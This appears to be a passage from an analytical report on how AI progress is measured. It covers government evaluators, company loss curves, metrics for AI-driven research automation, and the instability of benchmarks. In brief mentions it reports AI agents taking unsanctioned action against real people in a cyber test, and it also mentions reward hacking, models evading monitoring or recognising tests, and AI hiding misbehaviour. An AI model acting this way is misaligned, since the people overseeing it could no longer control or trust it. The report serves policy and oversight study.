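NIST has since started a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. According to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026), the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme resembles the old face-recognition tests more than a general record of AI progress.

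CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, built a prototype for the part of the 2021 proposal that concerns research. Analysts use a map that groups scientific papers by subject to find clusters that are growing quickly, including preprints because AI research moves faster than journals do. A subject expert then checks the field's benchmarks to see whether the extra papers have brought better performance. CSET tried this on speaker recognition, image synthesis and re-identification (recognising the same person in footage from different cameras).

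The second step matters because a fashionable subject can attract thousands of papers without advancing. CSET said that it was not forecasting anything and that no single element of its method was new. The method is also only as good as the literature it draws on, and AI companies now keep important facts about their best models out of that literature.

### Public goods, legal powers and permanence

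Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from benefiting. Weather records come close, and so would a reliable record of AI progress. Investors, regulators and forecasters could all use it, but each would rather somebody else paid, so private money tends to fall short. Someone also has to keep the record as events happen, because outsiders can't test a model once its developer has withdrawn it, just as nobody can go back to measure last year's rainfall.

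This argument works only if the public body publishes what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Such results may help ministers a great deal, but outside forecasters can't use them.

The argument from legal powers goes beyond what Whittlestone and Clark wanted. They thought governments could work with what any customer could learn, and they explicitly rejected privileged access to companies' internal information. That position was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record on 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those released in 2026. An agency limited to public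 sources therefore could not tell how much recent progress came from larger training runs.

*The Closing Window* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the 2021 paper. It calls for laws that require companies to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks to governments, and that protect employees who blow the whistle. Governments would watch especially closely for progress in automating AI research, because they would need to know about it before a dangerous model existed. Without such reports, a company could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew about it. A philanthropic foundation can pay for more tests of public models, but it can't order a company to hand over its internal figures.

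Whittlestone and Clark also argued that projects at think tanks and companies may be short-lived, whereas a government can make measurement a permanent duty. The EFF's notebook of AI results, which was active for only one year, supports their point. But public programmes end too. CSET's closest forerunner was FUSE, which a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2010 to 2017 to detect emerging technologies from papers and patents. Permanence comes from a legal duty and a regular budget, and a government programme can lack both.

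### What the public bodies measure

Public bodies test AI for two purposes, and a good design for one can be a poor design for the other.

| | Tracking progress over time | Testing one model for danger |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How fast are capabilities changing? | Could this model help someone cause serious harm now? |
| Tasks | The same tasks for years, or new ones with a statistical link to the old | Whatever the current threat calls for |
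| Computing budget | The same for every model | As much as a determined attacker might spend |
| Publication | Regular and open | Sometimes secret, and ideally before release |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of results. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of its software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. The 50% time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks was doubling about every eight months. AISI used METR's method for this estimate but relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take people. AISI told readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

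In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than before. It later found a reason to be cautious about such trends. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an AI agent may use on a task, and raising that cap changes how capable a model looks and even how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. AISI also tests single models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

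In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download (CAISI, 2026). It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, gave competing models the same scaffolding and fixed token budgets, and used item response theory to put 35 models on one scale. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

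CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On three public mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate software into another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also compared costs with the similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both models had solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

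This is good evidence for public measurement, because an independent body with private tests corrected a developer's account of its own model. It also shows why one public body is not enough. AISI assessed only cyber skills, in the same model and another open model, GLM-5.2, and estimated that they were four to seven months behind closed models. AISI's and CAISI's figures may both be right, since CAISI's covers five domains. Costa praised CAISI's combination of methods but found that the field lacks the overlapping long-term programmes researchers would need to estimate any one programme's bias.

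In July 2026 the two institutes also published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The assessment tested one model for danger, but CAISI compared the result with the trend for earlier models. A danger test can therefore add a data point to a long-term series if the evaluators plan for it.

The European Commission's AI Office is a regulator, better known for the rules it enforces than for its own measurement results. In 2025 it invited bids from contractors to help it evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That July, the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate when they expect to have a model that reaches the next tier of risk, and to state their assumptions. If the AI Office compared those estimates with what happened, it could build a rare record of how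 well companies forecast their own progress.

### Legal powers in Europe and the United States

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough. It can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

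The Commission has these powers to enforce rules, and they do not require it to publish a regular record of progress. The Act also largely excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far it covers models that a company uses only in-house. Those models may provide the clearest evidence of how much AI has begun to speed up AI research.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 calls for a benchmarking process to decide which AI models have advanced cyber capabilities, with NIST among the agencies consulted. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access to those models, and ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government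 Access* (2026) reports that the access period could last up to 30 days and that the benchmarking will be classified, which may protect the public but keeps the scores out of the public record.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

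The accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee complete a first compliance review by the same date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

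Auditors under the accord would check whether a company's controls work rather than record how capabilities change from year to year. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects to this arrangement and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies and the vendors they choose. That overlooks AISI's and CAISI's tests, but it describes the accord's auditors well.

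### Hiring, politics and cooperation

Critics doubt that governments can hire the people this work needs, since AI companies pay far more and recruit faster. CAISI's recent experience gives this doubt some support. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (The National CIO Review, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny and still without a permanent leader.

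Britain's experience suggests that public institutions can hire quickly. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, about six months after it began, roughly as many people as METR employed in total two years later. A public body can also buy in skills, as Whittlestone and Clark recommended. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of risks in chemistry developed through a partnership with the American centre.

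Political control is a more serious problem. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News said that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

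The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared after the reported order, and on November 24 the centre invited comments on NIST's draft guidance on measuring the extra ability that AI gives its users, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But forecasters need the whole series of results. If officials can choose which ones to publish, the published results may give a biased picture even when each is accurate.

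Influence inside government can be just as fragile. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in mid-2026, and CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. CAISI's findings had little apparent effect on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Whittlestone and Clark had warned of a similar failure, in which a measurement body lacks a firm connection to the people who make decisions.

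Supporters can reply that statistical offices face similar pressure, and that many governments protect them with release dates fixed in advance and rules that keep ministers away from the figures. An AI measurement body could have the same protection. AISI has at least shown that a public institute can publish awkward news about itself, by disclosing in 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

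One objection is that public evaluators see only what companies let them see. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. CAISI's access to unreleased American models depends on agreements with their developers, which CAISI extended in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A company that dislikes a result could make the next test harder to arrange.

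Some measurements need nothing from the developer. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware. The Kimi K3 assessment needed more than public access, because the institutes compared that model with American models whose safeguards had been switched off. Measuring a model's full capability before release, or its effect on a company's own research, requires either the company's goodwill or the kind of power that the EU now has.

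### How to recognise a public body that leads

METR, a nonprofit, currently leads in measuring AI progress. It produced 52 (73%) of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's sample. The sample overstates METR's share, because Costa chose systems partly to compare training compute with METR's time horizons. But AISI's use of METR's method to plot its cyber results is also evidence of METR's lead. If a public body took over that role, a broader audit would show it supplying much of the data, and forecasters and companies would cite its series even when they had their own figures.

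A public institution leading this work would also have to publish on schedule when the results were unwelcome at home. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 all concern Chinese models, and an American government has little reason to suppress findings that they trail American ones. Regular published assessments of unreleased American models, continuing after a change of president, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

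The hardest test for public institutions is obtaining information that only the companies can produce. The AI Office could use its powers to measure how much AI speeds up research at several developers, using the same method at each. Even if it published only a combined figure, it would have measured something that METR can only estimate. Until a public body does this, the developers will know more about the pace of AI progress than the governments that oversee them.

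## The case that AI companies will do most of the measuring

AI developers know more about their models than anyone else because they can't build them without measuring them. A company planning a large training run has to decide which method to use, how much data and computing power to commit, and whether to continue if early results disappoint. Since at least 2019, OpenAI has tracked how well its models predict text, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but it published the record of its recent models only in November 2026.

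Companies also have advantages over outside evaluators. They can test a model months before the public knows it exists. They keep records of their training runs, including the failures, and employ the people who can interpret them. They have enough computing power to repeat an experiment at several scales, which a nonprofit can rarely afford.

Some of the most informative measurements take a developer very little work. METR's time horizons depend on thousands of hours of timed human work, but a developer can calculate pretraining loss by running a model over text kept out of training, without timing people or grading answers. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Outsiders usually can't calculate the same figure, because companies sell access to finished models but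 keep the base model, the version that exists after pretraining alone, to themselves.

If companies do most of the work, the field could grow large and still fail the test of participation, because one kind of institution would produce nearly all the data. Outsiders might also struggle to see much of the growth, since company staff have less reason to found journals or train newcomers.

### Why pacing needs shared measures

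A company can use such figures privately for years, but the debate about how fast AI should advance has given companies a reason to share them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier AI development. A company that slows down while its rivals secretly carry on falls behind without making anyone safer, so any agreement needs a quantity that each company can report and the others can believe.

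Amodei's call has already influenced what companies publish. Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay when explaining why OpenAI had released its loss figures, which show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage. Anthropic presented its own metrics as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development.

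What companies need to measure depends on what they agree to limit. They would need a measure of capability to cap capability, but only something closer to accounting to cap computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, so somebody has to decide which uses count. They set three conditions for a definition: restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

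The simplest definition that meets these conditions counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can spend the rest of their computing power on safety. They would still rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A company that trains a model to find faults in code, for example, might call this safety research, although the same skill would improve its coding product. Only the company has the records needed to sort thousands of such jobs, and it has the strongest motive to sort them in its own favour.

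### How pretraining loss works

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. After the first three words, the model has given some probability to "chocolate", and the higher that probability, the better the prediction. To calculate the loss, a developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each token that actually came next, then averages the results over the whole text:

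L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the correct ones. OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is L, so it is the same number as the loss.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. Their average, the loss, is 0.768, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach zero on new text, because writers make choices that nobody could predict.

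Different companies' figures are hard to compare because each company has its own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. In the example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1. A second model could give the text the same probability but divide it into six shorter tokens instead of three. The negative logarithms would still add up to 2.303, but dividing by six would give a loss of 0.384 and a perplexity of 1.47. The second model would look much better, although both models predict the text equally well.

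Differences between tokenizers matter for any common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to a fixed limit. Several OpenAI researchers replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would not be hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, because dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the discrepancy.

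Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is more predictable than other code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic therefore considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable. But the tokenizer affects the slopes too. In the example, the second tokenizer would halve both the loss and the rate at which it falls.

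### What OpenAI disclosed

The figures that Pachocki published on November 22, 2026, begin with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot whose loss The Rupture Brief gives as about 0.99. Models began to resolve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. The gain in ability is large, but the change looks small when the losses are converted into probabilities. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%.

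Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main alignment checks to work less well by then, and models to get better at recognising tests.

He therefore proposed "common limits" on development, based on perplexity and other measurements. In an interview published on December 7, he told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point." Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

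How soon developers would reach such a limit depends on how fast their loss falls. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham put OpenAI's rate before February 2026 at 0.022 a year. At that rate, a developer whose loss was 0.76 would take about 2.7 years to reach 0.70. At the later rate of 0.156 a year, it would take less than five months. If the faster rate lasts, companies have very little time to agree on a limit and develop better monitoring.

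A loss curve predicts future loss much better than it predicts what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark but still considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against capabilities that nobody has yet identified.

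### Whether the bend is real

The sevenfold increase in speed comes from one way of fitting lines to 13 points. Other ways give increases of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's analysis. Cotra and colleagues left an unreleased OpenAI model out of their fit, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it.

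The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible because OpenAI admits that its held-out text is small. He also reports a concern about tokenizers, because OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text and so a higher loss per token. Without a correction, the switch would make the newer models look worse than they were and OpenAI's earlier progress look too slow. That could exaggerate the bend, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

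The training data could also have affected the curve. A developer that puts more code into pretraining will probably get a lower loss on code, without an equal improvement elsewhere. Raschka thinks some gains in pretraining may come from choices about data, such as how much code to include. He would also like to see the losses plotted against the number of operations used in training. OpenAI plotted them against dates, so a reader can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

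A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the date of the bend. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research to computing power it hadn't been able to use well, and the fast decline may end when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

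Anthropic's curve, published in December, offers a partial test. Techkoll reports that METR also found that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though the acceleration was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's stayed relatively flat. This fits gw's account of OpenAI. But the fall in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up, so a backlog at OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Outsiders could make this comparison only after both companies published their curves, which is a strong argument for measurement by companies.

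Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. In a December 5 note, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example by working through a problem step by step before answering. This skill raises scores on the tests behind the indices but barely affects loss.

OpenAI's history is consistent with that suggestion. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later stages of training. OpenAI may therefore have changed the source of its progress in 2026 more than the speed. METR presented the idea as a hypothesis in a note that had received less review than its reports.

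### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures for pacing. He argued that developers must not let recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, happen without human oversight. He did not think loss alone could support the limits needed to prevent this, and listed three drawbacks.

The most basic problem with loss as a measure is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared models by their loss and by their score on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's report on four OpenAI models illustrates the problem.

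| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but by only 0.002 in loss. A rule against any model with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Likewise, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

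Kaplan also warned that a company can change its model's loss by adjusting the mix of training data or the format of the test. Developers usually want a good score on a benchmark, but a company close to a limit would want a bad one, which is easier to get. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expected that a developer could raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim thought perplexity would be harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he agreed deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be easy. A secret test set would make sabotage harder, but someone other than the developers would have to hold it.

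The remaining drawback is that a limit on loss could change what companies do. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". One danger is reward hacking, which METR has seen in its own tests. Anthropic also argues, as Lorica notes, that developers could spend a pause finding better ways to train models and might then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. For a similar reason, Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power to limits on capability.

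Kaplan's alternative, as oaoage summarises it, is to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these than loss alone, but they would be much more expensive. Loss needs no human baselines and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, whereas a capability index needs a steady supply of new tests, and evaluators would have to work out how to measure evasion in a model that may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

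### Measuring how much of the research AI does

AI's effect on AI research may be what forecasters most need to know, because a self-reinforcing loop would change the course of progress. It is also what AI companies are best placed to measure, since nearly all the evidence is in their own code, staff records and budgets.

In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed more than a dozen metrics for this purpose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They considered existing data inadequate because benchmarks mostly test software engineering and reveal little about how much AI speeds up a real research team. Benchmarks also don't measure consequences, such as how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of results from three measurements of its own, which overlap considerably with the metrics in the March paper.

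| Question | Anthropic's measurement | Related metrics from Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI research does AI perform? | The share of research and development that AI performs | Tests of research skills, randomised comparisons of people and AI, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time |
| Can people still oversee the work? | How well people oversee the actions of AI agents | AI use in high-stakes decisions, reviews of how well past oversight worked, incidents of subversion by AI, lists of what AI has permission to do |
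| What resources go into it? | How the company allocates its computing power | Distribution of computing power, number of researchers, capital share of research spending |

The capital share is the part of the research budget spent on things like computers instead of people. A company that spends $80 million on computing and $20 million on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If AI systems take over researchers' work, the share should rise. It would also rise if chips became more expensive, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI were used more for important decisions while more faults were being found in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

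They focus on the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results or by improving the tools they check with. It could also widen the gap, because AI systems produce far more code and experiments than people can review, and because researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If a company reported only AI's share of the work, readers wouldn't learn whether people could still control that work, so Anthropic's decision to publish figures on both is a strength.

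Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how quickly AI automates safety research and capabilities research. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. If they are right, AI could advance dangerous capabilities faster than the safeguards against them.

They recommend that companies track 11 of the metrics. They name only two figures, the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power, as feasible places for outside groups to start making estimates from public sources. Outsiders could also design surveys and build software for recording researchers' time, but the companies would have to use them.

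The companies' reports so far don't agree. METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress considerably, but in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

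Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression the next month. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been using a looser definition. Outsiders can't tell, because Google DeepMind calculates the index internally. They also can't tell whether Anthropic benefits more from AI than Google DeepMind does or measures the benefit differently.

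### What companies choose to publish

The main objection to relying on companies is that they decide which figures to release and when. The Rupture Brief complains that under OpenAI's proposal each company would score itself on its own private code. A company could publish a metric after a good year and drop it once the results became embarrassing. A forecaster who used the published figures would then have a biased sample, even if every number was correct.

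OpenAI's answer is partly that disclosure has put it at a disadvantage. The loss figures helped its competitors, and a METR employee, speaking personally, called OpenAI's recent data "amazingly valuable to the public". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Disclosure is more credible when it harms the company that makes it. But a curve that shows rapid progress also appeals to investors and recruits, so the harm is weaker evidence of credibility than it would be if the figures had made OpenAI look bad.

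Competition may limit how much companies can hide. When OpenAI published its curve, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic. On November 30 Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and Anthropic did so four days later. Public pressure may not have caused Anthropic's decision, but a company that stays silent after a rival discloses its figures invites suspicion that it is hiding something. Competition has this effect only on measures that at least one company is willing to publish, and no company has a reason to go first on a measure that would make them all look bad.

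Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report commercially sensitive metrics, such as their capital share and incidents of subversion by AI, to governments in confidence, and that governments could then publish industry-wide totals. Forecasters would be unable to compare companies using these totals, but no single company could interrupt the series when its results were poor. Companies could still decline to report until a law required it.

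Anthropic's answer goes further than OpenAI's. The Rupture Brief found no provision for outside checks in either of OpenAI's essays. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the three Anthropic has published. METR has already assessed Anthropic's progress from inside the company, but only a redacted version of its report is public. Embedded evaluators could catch false figures, but to correct the bias in what companies publish, they would also need the right to release accurate figures that the company would rather keep private.

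## The case that the measures are too weak to support a forecasting science

Even if every AI developer published accurate figures on time, those figures might not support useful forecasts. Sceptics of AI forecasting generally accept that AI systems are improving, and many think they are improving fast. But they doubt that existing scores measure anything stable enough for forecasters to predict a date by extending the trend. If they are right, a larger field would produce more numbers without improving the forecasts.

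Costa planned to predict AI milestones from public records up to August 12, 2026. The records were too patchy for that analysis, so Costa audited them instead, collecting 144 dated events about 62 AI systems. According to Costa, a dated forecast needs a clearly defined target, a quantity that tracks progress towards it, and enough systems with public figures for both. The quantity must also mean the same thing from year to year.

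### Scores that change with the test

A model's benchmark score depends on the version of the test, the prompt, the tools the model may use, its computing budget and the grader. Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores when a different language model graded them.

METR had the same problem when it revised its time-horizon test in January 2026. The revision, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53 and changed the software used to run them. On the old tasks alone, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 minutes to 78. The new tasks generally had a larger effect. The whole revision shortened the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and lengthened GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

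With METR's new task set, estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the new set an improvement.

Costa compared the two versions using seven models that had been tested on both. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, so a twofold difference between two models' horizons on the old version corresponded to a difference of about 2.3 times on the new one. A slope of 1 would have meant that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the growth rate unchanged.

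Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long after Claude Opus 4.5 a model will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR's old figures for the horizon and the doubling time give about 28 months, and the new figures give about 21. The revision kept most of the tasks but still moved the date by more than half a year. An error of that size is serious for someone deciding between 2027 and 2028, but small for someone deciding between 2028 and 2048.

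Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390. A distortion must be about 25% for a comparison of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models tested on both versions. An evaluator could therefore revise a test and change the apparent rate of progress by 10% without noticing.

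### Scales without equal units

Equal gains in a benchmark score do not necessarily represent equal amounts of progress, whereas a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. Going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may take more or less progress than going from 85% to 95%, depending on which questions are left.

A forecaster who extends a trend in benchmark scores has to choose a scale on which to extend it. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% one year and 80% the next. A straight line through the percentages predicts an impossible 110% for the third year. A straight line through the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer predicts 94%. Both lines pass through the same two scores, so the data can't show which to use.

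Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, the gaps between models were about the same size on both tests, with a slope of 0.976. The slope was similar, 1.043, using probit, another scale designed for percentages. These are the more sensible choices. The slope rose to 1.312 in percentage points and 1.984 using the logarithm of the score. But MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, and a slope near 1 doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

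Time horizons have the same difficulty, even though hours are real units, because an hour of horizon can't be a constant unit of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If every hour counted equally, that one release would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI put together. METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, but this is also an assumption.

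In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested it on METR's public data. They started from METR's logistic curve but estimated a separate ability for each system and one slope shared by all systems.

In their first alternative, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of task length with a curve fitted to the data. The curve can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls.

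The second alternative model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and lets related tasks resemble each other. It accounts for the tendency of a system's repeated attempts at one task to end the same way. The starting model implied that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six attempts at one task therefore give much less information than single attempts at six different tasks.

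Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting each model to four groups and predicting the results in the fifth. Both alternatives did better than the starting model on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gains were largest for systems in the middle of the range, but for most individual systems they were too small to distinguish from chance.

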